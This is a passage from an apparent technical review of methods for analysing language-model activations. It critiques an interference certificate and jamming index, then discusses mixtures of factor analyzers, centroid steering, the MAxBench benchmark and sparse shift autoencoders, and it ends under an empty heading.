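To get a bound, Javidnia rounds R up to a whole number r, projects every atom onto the cluster's r leading PCA directions, and rescales the results to length one. The bound then applies to any subset of k atoms in which every pair has a weight of at least τ. The proof has five steps:

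1. Put the inner products of the k projected atoms into a k × k matrix. Each atom has length one, so the diagonal entries are 1 and the trace is k.
2. The projected atoms lie in r dimensions, so the matrix has at most r nonzero eigenvalues. None of them is negative, and they add up to k.
3. When r numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. Here each would be k/r, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least r(k/r)² = k²/r.
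4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Removing the k ones on the diagonal leaves at least k²/r − k for the squared overlaps.
5. Every overlap has a weight of at least τ, so the energy of the subset is at least τ(k²/r − k).

For k = 40, r = 10 and τ = 0.05, the squared overlaps add up to at least 160 − 40 = 120, and the bound is 6. If k is no larger than r, the atoms can all be perpendicular and the bound is zero.

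The Welch bound on the largest overlap comes from the same argument. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives it by dividing the total squared overlap by the number of pairs, since the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average. In this example the average is 120/1,560, so at least one pair must overlap by the square root of that, about 0.28, or more.

The same paper cautions that the bound doesn't show which pair of atoms overlaps or how harmful the overlap is. The total doesn't show this either. Suppose the 40 atoms consist of four sets of 10 perpendicular directions. If the four sets are identical, every atom has three exact copies, and no decoder can tell the copies apart. Rotating the sets relative to one another replaces the copies with many mild overlaps, typically about 0.3, but the total remains 120.

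### What the certificate tests

Javidnia calls a cluster certified if its bound is positive. The slack is the measured energy of the subset divided by the bound.

| What varied | Certified clusters, out of 40 | Median slack | Smallest slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, five values | 34–35 | 7.2–8.2 | About 1.2 |
| 128, 256 or 512 atoms, with two sparsity settings | 34–36 | 6.7–8.6 | 1.20 |
| Llama layers 4, 8, 12, 20 and 24 | 36–39 | 6.0–8.3 | Not given |
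| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38 | 6.8 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40 | 3.4 | 1.98 |

The paper presents zero violations, meaning no slack below 1, as one of its main results. But the proof guarantees this for any atoms and any model, so a violation could only have come from a programming or rounding error. Even 40 random directions in 10 dimensions satisfy the inequality, with squared overlaps that add up to 156 on average, above the minimum of 120. The result shows that the code computes both sides of the inequality consistently, but it provides no information about Llama.

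Coverage depends on the data, because a certified cluster needs more than r atoms whose gradients all vary together. The threshold τ determines how strict this requirement is, but the paper gives neither its value nor the rule for choosing the subset of atoms. Lowering τ can also raise the bound. For example, if reducing τ from 0.05 to 0.01 enlarged the subset from 40 atoms to 100, the bound would rise from 6 to 9. With a low enough τ, almost any cluster with r below 256 would qualify. The threshold was presumably not that low, since four to six of Llama's clusters failed at layer 16.

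A typical slack of 7 also means the guaranteed interference is only about a seventh of the interference the formula measures. The difference could come partly from weights well above τ and partly from atoms concentrated in a few of the r directions.

The runs with different seeds draw new gradient samples and refit the dictionaries, so they provide evidence that coverage doesn't depend on one draw. They aren't fully independent, because clusters contain about 1,560 activations on average, and two draws of 512 from a cluster of that size share about a third of their members. The paper's tests with different numbers of links and PCA directions add no evidence here, since this part of the analysis uses neither setting and the results are therefore identical. Javidnia's null control with random directions covers only shearing and holonomy, so the published results don't show how many clusters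 would be certified with random atoms or random gradients.

### Where the index fails to track the energy

The jamming index would be useful if it could predict which clusters have the most interference. Javidnia tests this across the 40 clusters by correlating the index with the interference energy of all the projected atoms.

| Model | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.62 |
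| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | −0.08 |

The main analysis uses layer 16 of Llama, where the correlation is fairly strong, and Javidnia concludes from it that the index has predictive value. In the appendix, Javidnia acknowledges that the relationship does not hold across models and varies greatly with depth. The larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since with 40 clusters, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.79 for Llama's layer 16 and from −0.29 to 0.34 for Qwen.

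The correlation also depends on the method's settings. At layer 16 of Llama, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.66 across the six dictionary settings. It was higher with the stronger sparsity setting at every dictionary size. It also fell from 0.70 with 64 clusters to 0.38 with 256.

Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because the index and the energy both depend on the effective rank R. Dividing by a smaller R raises the index. A smaller R also means projecting the atoms into fewer dimensions, where random directions have larger overlaps (their average squared overlap is 1/r). The weights tend to rise as well, because gradients confined to a few directions are more strongly correlated. So we would expect a positive correlation even if the atoms were random.

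The sparse codes affect only the index, since the energy formula doesn't contain them. If R were similar in all of Gemma's clusters, the index would vary mainly with the participation count, and the energy would have little reason to follow it. The paper doesn't tabulate the effective ranks, so this explanation is a guess. A simple test would be to correlate the energy with 1/R alone. If that correlation were as strong as the one with the jamming index, counting active atoms would add nothing.

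Leaving out the codes is also a problem for the energy, because features interfere only when they are active together. Forty atoms in 10 dimensions must overlap, but a sparse decoder may still recover them if only two or three are active at a time. In the earlier examples, the same cluster could have both a jamming index of 0.5, which suggests spare room, and a certified interference of 6.

### Projection creates overlap

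*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that dictionaries for language models usually have many more atoms than the activations have dimensions. The local dictionaries have fewer atoms than dimensions, although Javidnia describes them as overcomplete. The space has 3,072 dimensions, so 256 atoms can all be perpendicular, and even the largest dictionary tested has only 512 atoms, a sixth of the number of dimensions.

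A small dictionary can also behave differently from a large one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) deliberately used sparse autoencoders with 5 to 50 atoms, on 1,536-dimensional activations in one of its models. It describes them as effectively clustering subspaces, because so few atoms must capture the main axes of variation.

The local dictionaries could still be overcomplete within a smaller subspace, which Javidnia's formal definition allows, but the paper does not report how many dimensions the atoms span.

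The overlap in the certificate comes instead from projecting the atoms to r dimensions. For example, three unit-length atoms along the axes of three-dimensional space can be projected onto the diagonal line that makes equal angles with all three. Each projection has length 0.58. Rescaling the projections to unit length makes them identical, so every pairwise overlap rises from 0 to 1. Their squared overlaps add up to 9 − 3 = 6, as the bound for k = 3 and r = 1 requires, even though the original atoms don't overlap.

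Rescaling exaggerates the effect because it gives an atom that lies almost entirely outside the r dimensions as much influence as one that lies inside. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) cites a form of the Welch bound for vectors of unequal length, which makes rescaling unnecessary. Suppose each of the 40 atoms in the worked example has 10% of its squared length inside the 10 dimensions. Without rescaling, the trace is 4 instead of 40, so the squared entries sum to at least 4²/10 = 1.6. The diagonal accounts for 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, which leaves at least 1.2 for the overlaps and lowers the certified interference from 6 to 0.06.

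The model's predictions may depend on directions that the projection removes, which weakens the case for projecting. The number of directions kept, r, comes from the gradients, but PCA on the activations chooses the directions by variance. The directions of greatest variance need not be the ones that affect predictions, and in GPT-2's final layer, low-variance directions mattered a great deal. Llama's next layer also receives all 3,072 entries, so it can use differences between atoms that the projection removes.

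Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* why overlapping atoms need not interfere, even in the full space. They distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that a linear probe uses to read it. Two features interfere when one feature's probe has a large inner product with the other's representation vector.

The atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) returns 1 for the first atom and 0 for the second, and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so both features can be read perfectly. Any set of linearly independent atoms has exact probes of this kind, and 256 atoms in 3,072 dimensions can easily be linearly independent. However, because the atoms overlap, both probes have length 1.25 and can magnify noise by up to that factor.

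Nonlinear decoders can tolerate even more overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in one dimension, where they must overlap completely. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but the share a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become sparser.

Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that they reinforce each other and improve the reconstruction. The interference energy squares every overlap, so helpful overlaps raise it just as harmful ones do.

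### Few samples and surprising tokens

Javidnia uses 512 gradient samples per cluster. The published algorithm collects activations and gradients together before fitting the dictionary, so the dictionary apparently comes from the same 512 activations. A dictionary of 256 atoms would then have only two activations per atom. A dictionary of 512 could store every activation as an atom, much as ITDA does by design, and describe each one with a single coefficient. It would fit those activations well but might reconstruct the rest of the cluster poorly. The paper doesn't report reconstruction errors for either the sampled activations or new ones.

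The gradient matrix also depends on which tokens actually followed. Javidnia calls it a Fisher or Gauss–Newton matrix, but gradients at those tokens give the empirical Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix averages over next tokens drawn from the model's predictions and measures how sensitive those predictions are to a change in the activation. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that researchers often confuse the empirical Fisher matrix with the other two, although it is not generally equivalent to either.

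The difference can be large in a small sample. Suppose a model correctly gives one token a 99% probability and another 1% at every position. The squared gradient along the difference between the two tokens' scores (logits) is 0.0001 when the likely token follows and 0.98 when the unlikely one does. About five of 512 samples will end in the unlikely token, and those five account for 99% of the trace of G. The effective rank can then be no higher than about 5, however many directions affect the model's predictions.

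Averaging over both possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, would make every position contribute 0.0099. With enough data, the two averages agree in this example, but only because the model's probabilities are correct. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that the conditions for agreement are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the empirical matrix may miss useful information about the curvature of the loss.

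Most predictions in ordinary text are less certain than in this example, so the distortion should be milder. Even without such outliers, a finite sample tends to underestimate the effective rank. If the gradients followed a normal distribution with a true effective rank of 100, a sample of 512 would typically give an estimate of about 84. Outliers and finite sampling both lower r, which makes it easier for a subset to have more than r atoms and raises the certified interference.

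### Mapping gradients to atoms

Soft thresholding sets every small projection to zero, so a sparse code is not a linear function of the activation x. Javidnia, however, writes the code as z = Dx, which is linear.

The step from g to Dg also assumes that Dg is the gradient with respect to the code. If the columns of E are the atoms and x = Ez, increasing a coefficient moves the activation along its atom. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is then Eᵀg, which equals Dg for every g only if D is the transpose of E.

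For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), suppose the loss gradient is g = (0, 1). Moving along the first atom doesn't change the loss, and moving along the second raises it at a rate of 0.8, so the correct gradient with respect to the coefficients is (0, 0.8). An encoder that recovers the coefficients exactly has the two probes from the previous example as its rows, so it would give Dg = (−0.75, 1.25). With these values, ε = 0 and only this one gradient, the pair would have a weight of 1, although the first atom has no effect on the loss. The correct gradient gives a weight of 0 for any ε above zero.

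The paper also uses the letter D for the dictionary itself, which suggests that one matrix serves as both encoder and dictionary. If so, Dg is the correct gradient, and only the description of the codes as linear is wrong. But the weights then have another problem, because overlapping atoms automatically have correlated gradients. If the gradients vary equally in all directions of the activation space, G is proportional to the matrix of inner products between atoms, and with ε = 0 the weight of each pair is the absolute size of its overlap. The largest weights would then go to the atoms that overlap most, even though the gradients contained no information about which overlaps matter. A useful null control would be to replace the real gradients with random vectors, which would show how much of the weighting comes from the atoms alone.

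The constant ε in the weights affects the result as well. (The paper writes τ for this constant and τ⋆ for the threshold that appears as τ above.) Without it, two atoms that barely affect the loss could have a weight of 1 as long as their tiny gradients were perfectly correlated. Take two atoms whose gradients are perfectly correlated and equally strong, with ε = 0.01:

| Gᵢᵢ and Gⱼⱼ | Weight with ε = 0 | Weight with ε = 0.01 |
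|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 |

Whether ε suppresses atoms that the codes rarely use depends on how the gradients enter G. In Javidnia's formula, an atom's gradient doesn't depend on whether the atom is active. An atom with a nonzero coefficient in only one of 512 activations can therefore have as large a diagonal entry as one that is always active, and ε would leave its weights nearly unchanged. If G counted only the gradients of active atoms, a rarely used atom would have a small diagonal entry and ε would reduce its weights. Setting ε to zero in that version would wrongly give two atoms a weight of 1 based on a single token if each was active only once, in the same activation.

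The same ε can also have different effects in different models. If one model's activations are 10 times larger than another's but lead to the same predictions, its gradients are 10 times smaller and the entries of its G are 100 times smaller. With ε = 0.01, that could reduce a weight from 0.91 to 0.09, as in the table. Javidnia doesn't give the value of ε, so it is unclear whether this contributes to the differences between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of the average diagonal entry of G would make the weights independent of the scale of the activations.

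## Modelling activations as a mixture of low-rank Gaussians

Javidnia's procedure sets the borders between clusters before fitting a basis to each one, so the directions in which a cluster spreads do not affect which activations belong to it. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) fits the clusters and their bases together. In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) argue that each task helps with the other, because different features may be correlated in different clusters, and clusters may look more separate once distance takes those correlations into account. Shafran and colleagues applied MFA to language models, to their knowledge for the first time.

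### Factor analysis

Factor analysis describes a cloud of points by a few shared causes plus separate noise in every coordinate:

x = Wz + ε

Here z is a vector of a few factors, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each column of W, called a loading, gives how much x shifts in the full space when one factor increases by 1. The noise ε is independent across coordinates and can have a different variance in each. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of those variances, the covariance of x is WWᵀ + Ψ.

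Factor analysis differs from PCA in having a noise term. Suppose the first three of four coordinates all equal one shared factor plus noise of variance 0.1, and the fourth is pure noise of variance 5. The first PCA direction is the fourth coordinate, because no other direction has as much variance. Factor analysis with one factor attributes the fourth coordinate's variance to noise and finds the direction that the other three share.

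That advantage depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the space by 45° in the plane of the third and fourth coordinates correlates the noise in the two new coordinates, so a single factor can no longer fit the data. The rotation preserves all distances, and the PCA directions would rotate with the points. Two copies of a model that compute exactly the same thing, and differ only by such a rotation of the residual stream, could therefore give different factor analyses.

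### Regions with their own subspaces

An MFA gives each region, or component, its own centre and its own loadings:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The activations of component k then have a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. With ten factors in Llama-3.1-8B, Wₖ has 40,960 entries, while an unrestricted covariance matrix would have 8.4 million free entries. If πₖ is the share of activations that come from component k, the density of the whole cloud is

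p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

Training adjusts the centres, loadings, shares and noise variances to minimise the average of −log p(x). Ghahramani and Hinton derived an exact alternating algorithm for this, while Shafran and colleagues use gradient descent.

A fitted MFA assigns an activation to components by probability. The responsibility of component k is

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

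These values add up to 1 and take each region's shape into account. For example, let two equally common components in a plane have centres A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 1.5). Each has a single loading of (2, 0), which stretches it horizontally, and noise of variance 0.25 in each coordinate. The point (2, 0) is at a distance of 2 from A and 1.5 from B, so k-means would assign it to B. The MFA instead gives A a responsibility of 98%, because the point is offset from A along the components' long direction and from B along their short one.

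In thousands of dimensions, this soft assignment usually gives nearly all the probability to one component. If one component's average squared error per coordinate is lower than another's by 1% of the noise variance, their log-likelihoods over 4,096 coordinates differ by about 20. The better component is then about 800 million times more probable. This confidence is justified only if the errors are independent across coordinates, because correlated errors provide less evidence than this calculation implies.

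Within a component, the best estimate of the factors is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

In the example, the point (2, 0) has a coordinate of 0.94 in region A, so its offset from the centre is 0.94 × (2, 0) = (1.88, 0). The offset falls slightly short of the point because the formula treats part of the distance as noise.

When one component has nearly all the responsibility, the activation is approximately that component's centroid plus an offset, x ≈ μₖ + Wₖẑₖ. Otherwise, the reconstruction is an average over components, weighted by responsibility. This can also be read as a sparse code. An MFA with 32,000 components and ten factors has a dictionary of 352,000 columns, and a typical activation uses 11 of them, the centroid and ten loadings of a single component.

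### Training and stability

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components each, on activations from layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Every component has rank 10, or ten factors. Each MFA was trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large and varied text collection, which is about 3,100 activations per component at the largest size. They initialised the centres with k-means on a sample of 4 million activations, the loadings with random numbers, and the noise variances at 1.

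An appendix compares this start with two alternatives:

| Starting centres | Steps to converge | Mean distance between final centres | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.8 | 106.2 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 | 65.4 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.9 | 10.3 |

Initialising with k-means led to the best likelihood. Training from randomly chosen activations converged slightly sooner but to a worse solution, and training from purely random centres often ended in a poor one. This supports the choice of k-means, but it also means that the final regions depend on the starting point. The comparison doesn't show whether two k-means starts would lead to the same regions. One could test this by training from two k-means seeds, matching up the components and measuring the principal angles between their subspaces.

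The distances in the appendix provide little information about the loadings, whose main risk is ill-conditioning. If a region varies in only six directions, four columns of W have little to fit except noise, and Shafran and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping the rank low. The formula for ẑ also gives some protection, because adding the identity matrix before inverting keeps weak directions from magnifying errors. For the earlier pair of unit vectors with an inner product of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the activation could shift the least-squares coefficients by 0.1. With a noise variance of 0.1, the same error shifts the MFA coordinates by at most 0.009, but the offset then retains only 9% of any real variation in the weak direction.

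The individual loadings, however, can rotate within their subspace without changing the fit. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) adds that the numbering of the components in a mixture is also arbitrary, which complicates comparing two fits. Statisticians often remove the rotation by convention. *Extending mixtures of factor models using the restricted multivariate skew-normal distribution* (2013) describes the common choice of setting the upper-right triangle of the loading matrix to zero (45 entries for ten factors) and making its diagonal positive. The resulting loadings are unique, but they depend on the order of the coordinates and need not be meaningful.

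### What the regions contain

To find out what a region represents, Shafran and colleagues collected 25 contexts with high likelihood under it and had GPT-5-mini label them. Some regions are narrow, covering one word or pattern such as "National", while others cover a broad theme such as film genres. In Gemma, most regions are narrow when there are many components, but in Llama most are still broad even with 32,000 components. Three human annotators agreed with each other and with GPT-5-mini on all 29 regions in a test set.

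The proportions may partly reflect the model's assumption that all regions share the same noise variances. A region for the word "in" and a region for films are unlikely to have equal leftover variance. With shared noise, splitting a spread-out region improves the likelihood more than splitting a compact one, so spread-out regions tend to receive more components. Ghahramani and Hinton mention that each component could have its own noise variances, although Ψ could then no longer be interpreted as sensor noise, which would be the same in every region.

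The researchers also labelled individual loadings as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form, such as capital letters or punctuation), by comparing the 12 contexts with the highest coordinate on a loading to the 12 with the lowest. Broad regions had more semantic loadings and narrow ones more syntactic loadings, and the share of semantic loadings rose with the number of components. In the "National" region, one loading promotes words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress".

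These labels are less reliable. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another, with a mean Cohen's κ of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement with GPT-5-mini was somewhat better, at 0.44. Annotators rarely chose "no pattern", even though each loading is one arbitrary direction within its subspace. Either most directions in these subspaces are meaningful, or people and language models can find a theme in almost any 12 contexts. Labelling randomly grouped contexts from the same region would help distinguish between these explanations.

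The researchers conclude that the model often represents a concept by a group of nearby regions. For each of 670 components from the 8,000-component MFAs, a language model judged how many of the three nearest components shared its main theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%, so on average 39% of neighbours matched. If matches occurred independently at that rate, 77% of components would have at least one and 6% would have three. The real matches are more concentrated, which suggests that some regions lie inside large themed neighbourhoods and others have no related neighbours. There is no published rate for randomly chosen components, so it is hard to say how much of the 61% is due to closeness.

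### How much ten directions leave out

The researchers compared the reconstruction error of MFAs, public SAEs and k-means on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. K-means replaces each activation with its nearest centre. The table gives the mean squared error, with 32,000 components for MFA and k-means.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
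| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The paper states that SAEs have the lower error in every setting, but this is not true in two of these four rows of its table. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. It would be surprising if a properly applied SAE did worse than k-means, which approximates each activation with a single stored point, so a possible explanation is a mismatch in how the SAE's inputs were scaled.

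The MFA's error is roughly 70–80% of the k-means error, so the ten local directions per region account for only about a quarter of the variation around the centres. This estimate is approximate because the two methods have different centres. The MFA treats the rest as noise, and that remainder is much larger than the tiny share Mabrok found in GPT-2, although the models and neighbourhood sizes differ.

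The rank of ten was a compromise between capturing local variation and limiting the compute needed for training. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest choosing the rank and the number of components by cross-validation, which means fitting several combinations and keeping the one that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. Even then, using a single rank for all regions would be a limitation, since a region for one word may need a different number of directions than a region for a whole theme.

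An MFA also models only the activations it was trained on. Shafran and colleagues warn that it still assigns an activation from an unfamiliar part of the space to some component, even if none fits well. The reconstruction error is then high, which makes the failure detectable.

### The interpretability fraction

People could interpret more of an activation with an MFA than with an SAE. Both methods write the activation as a sum of parts. For an MFA these are the centroid and the offset, and for an SAE they are the active atoms times their coefficients. The interpretability fraction, which is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts, averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

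Weighting by length favours a decomposition with one long part. If a centroid is five times as long as the offset and is interpretable, the fraction is at least 0.83, even if nothing in the offset is interpretable. Part of the centroid's length carries no information about the region, because every centroid includes the average of all activations in the layer. The SAE's fraction leaves out the corresponding constant, the decoder bias.

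The reported spread suggests that this was not the main reason for the high score. Both averages are reported with ±0.2. If that is the standard deviation, it roughly matches 48 activations with a fraction of 1 and two with a fraction of 0. Frequent failures of the offset alone would have produced a smaller spread. Sampling error isn't a serious concern either, because even with only 50 activations per method, the typical error in each average would be about 0.03, and the gap is 0.67.

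The larger problem is that the researchers judged SAE atoms and MFA offsets differently. A language model judged each SAE atom by deciding whether its description in Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written descriptions, was relevant to the token. Graduate students judged each MFA offset by looking at the activation's ten nearest neighbours, measured in the region's ten coordinates. The offset passed if the activation shared a concept with those neighbours that was absent or much weaker among the ten farthest points.

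An SAE atom can therefore fail because its description is poor. An offset needs no description in advance, so the annotator can accept any concept that the neighbours share, and nearby activations often share something. The comparison would be fairer if annotators also applied the neighbour test to SAE codes. Repeating the test with ten random directions in place of Wₖ would help show whether the fitted subspace adds anything beyond ordinary closeness.

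### One region at a time

The two-part description is simple because the MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region. If an activation is instead a sum of several concepts, as in the model of Bhalla and colleagues, every combination needs its own region. Suppose a layer has 20 curved surfaces, each covered by ten flat patches, and any three surfaces can be active together. A method that adds patches needs 200 patches, while a mixture needs 1.14 million regions.

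Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data in *Structuring Sparsity*. They added up points from a few known circles, spheres and other shapes, then measured how much of each shape's contribution each method recovered. MFA recovered 38% of the variance and a standard SAE about 53%. Their block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but switch whole groups of atoms on and off together, recovered 93–97%.

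Responsibilities can't represent several concepts at once, because they are the probabilities that each component alone produced the activation. Two components with responsibilities of ½ each give the average of their reconstructions, not the sum. When Fel and colleagues kept the MFA's subspaces but added their contributions, recovery rose to about 88%, so the MFA had found most of the right subspaces but combined them wrongly. Fel and colleagues call the additive version a heuristic, because it no longer matches the probability model used in training.

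The synthetic data follow the additive model by design, so the test shows what happens if activations are sums but cannot establish that real activations are sums. The large leftover variance in Llama and Gemma is consistent with other active concepts adding to a region's own variation, but it would also appear if regions varied in more than ten directions.

### Finding variables that the model uses

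Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the parts of an MFA correspond to variables in the model's computation, using two tasks from the MIB benchmark. In RAVEL, the variable is a fact about an entity, such as its continent. In MCQA, it is the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question. A method has to isolate the part of the activation that holds the variable, and the score measures whether changing that part changes the model's answers as it should.

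| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
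| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DBM and DAS are supervised. DBM uses the task's examples to select a few basis vectors, and DAS learns directions from those examples. MFA outperforms the SAE in all eight rows and outperforms DBM in five, but DAS outperforms MFA in six. The MFA and SAE scores also involve some supervision, because DBM selects which parts of each model to use.

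For this table, the researchers trained small MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large ones trained on The Pile. They tried 25 to 250 components and ranks of 10 to 50, and reported the best combination. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of MFA's lead may come from more relevant training data. The scores are also close to each method's best across layers. In Gemma, the SAE does better than MFA on the Country variable in every layer from 6 to 12.

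Two further experiments separate the contributions of centroids and loadings. When DBM could select only centroids in Gemma, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. The region an activation is in apparently encodes the entity's continent, while the answer position depends on where the activation lies within that region.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the mixture with a single factor analysis of the same rank. It matched MFA on RAVEL, so MFA's advantage there doesn't depend on having many regions. On MCQA it scored only about 35 in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. PCA's results weaken that argument, because PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole layer, yet it scores 77.9 on MCQA in Gemma and beats MFA in Llama. The single factor analysis may have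 scored poorly on MCQA because it had too few directions rather than because it had only one region.

### Steering with centroids

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to change its output. Shafran and colleagues replaced the activation x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ, which moved it part of the way towards the centroid μₖ. They used the prompt "I think that" and tried 15 strengths for each of 250 centroids or SAE features. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the text expressed the target concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so it is low if either rating is low.

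In Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of SAEs. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Using more components did not consistently improve the score. ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, did better than every unsupervised method, as did prompting the model to discuss the concept.

MFA's advantage comes from the concept ratings. It scored lower than SAEs on fluency in most settings, for example 0.84–0.87 against 0.97 at Gemma's layer 6. Its advantage was smaller in a preliminary test on 100 other items at Gemma's layer 18, with mean scores of 0.24 for MFA and 0.195 for SAEs.

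In that preliminary test, adding the centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it roughly halved MFA's score, to 0.124. This fits the idea that a centroid is a location rather than a direction. SAE features worked slightly better when added.

Each method steered towards concepts it had found itself. A broad theme such as films is probably easier to express in a short text than a specific SAE feature, so the scores could differ even if both methods steered equally well. Using the same list of concepts for both methods would avoid this problem.

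### MAxBench

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) provides such a list, covering six concepts that have many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each concept, a method has to find a region or set of directions in the activation space. The benchmark samples points from that region or those directions and steers the model towards them while it answers ordinary questions. A language model then judges the answers. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of four ratings: whether the concept appears, whether the text is fluent, whether it follows the instruction, and how many different instances come up across the samples.

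Appapogu and colleagues trained their own MFAs on The Pile, with 9,000 components and ranks from 1 to 16. For each concept, they used the single component whose average responsibility was highest on examples of the concept compared with other text.

| Model | MFA | SAE | Single factor analysis | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
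| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

MFA steers better than SAEs in the two smaller models but worse in the two larger ones. A single factor analysis, fitted directly to examples of the concept, steers better than MFA in three of the four models, though its task is easier because it doesn't involve finding the concept within a model of all text. Prompting works best in every model except the smallest.

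MFA's results vary greatly between concepts. For days of the week, it scores 0.32 in Llama but between 1.34 and 1.55 in the other three models. Steering Llama with MFA also produced 64 animals outside the benchmark's list, but only four countries and three vehicles. This may be because MFA is limited to one component per concept. If Llama's MFA divides the days among several components, as Shafran and colleagues' findings about neighbouring components would suggest, the best single component covers only part of the week. Sampling from a group of neighbouring components would test this.

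The benchmark also tests how well a good centre works without fitted directions, using a baseline that samples points evenly in all directions around the concept's average activation. In Gemma-3-1B this baseline scores 1.39, nearly the same as MFA and not far below the best methods, which score about 1.6. In the other three models it scores between 0.31 and 0.63, far below methods that use the same centre with fitted directions. These results come from one layer per model, and the choice of layer can matter a great deal, as it did in Shafran and colleagues' own steering tests.

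## Sparse codes for changes of meaning around a sentence

The methods so far describe where an activation is, but researchers can also describe how it moves when they edit the text. If an activation is a sum of features, subtracting the activations of two slightly different sentences cancels every feature they share, so the difference should need fewer atoms than either activation. Subtraction also removes the large common component that can make ITDA's stored points overlap.

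In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on such differences and proved when the result is unique. Their theorem assumes that concepts combine linearly and that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent. It also assumes that, for each concept, the text pairs that leave it unchanged collectively change all the others. Under these assumptions, the sparsest exact code recovers the change in each concept, up to order and scale. On simple word pairs with correlated concepts, their codes scored 0.90 out of 1 for matching the concept labels, against 0.50–0.58 for ordinary SAEs. On prompts about refusing requests, the advantage was much smaller (0.62 against 0.57–0.61).

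In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) look for atoms that respond when an edit changes the meaning of a sentence, but not when a paraphrase changes only its wording.

### Paraphrases and edits

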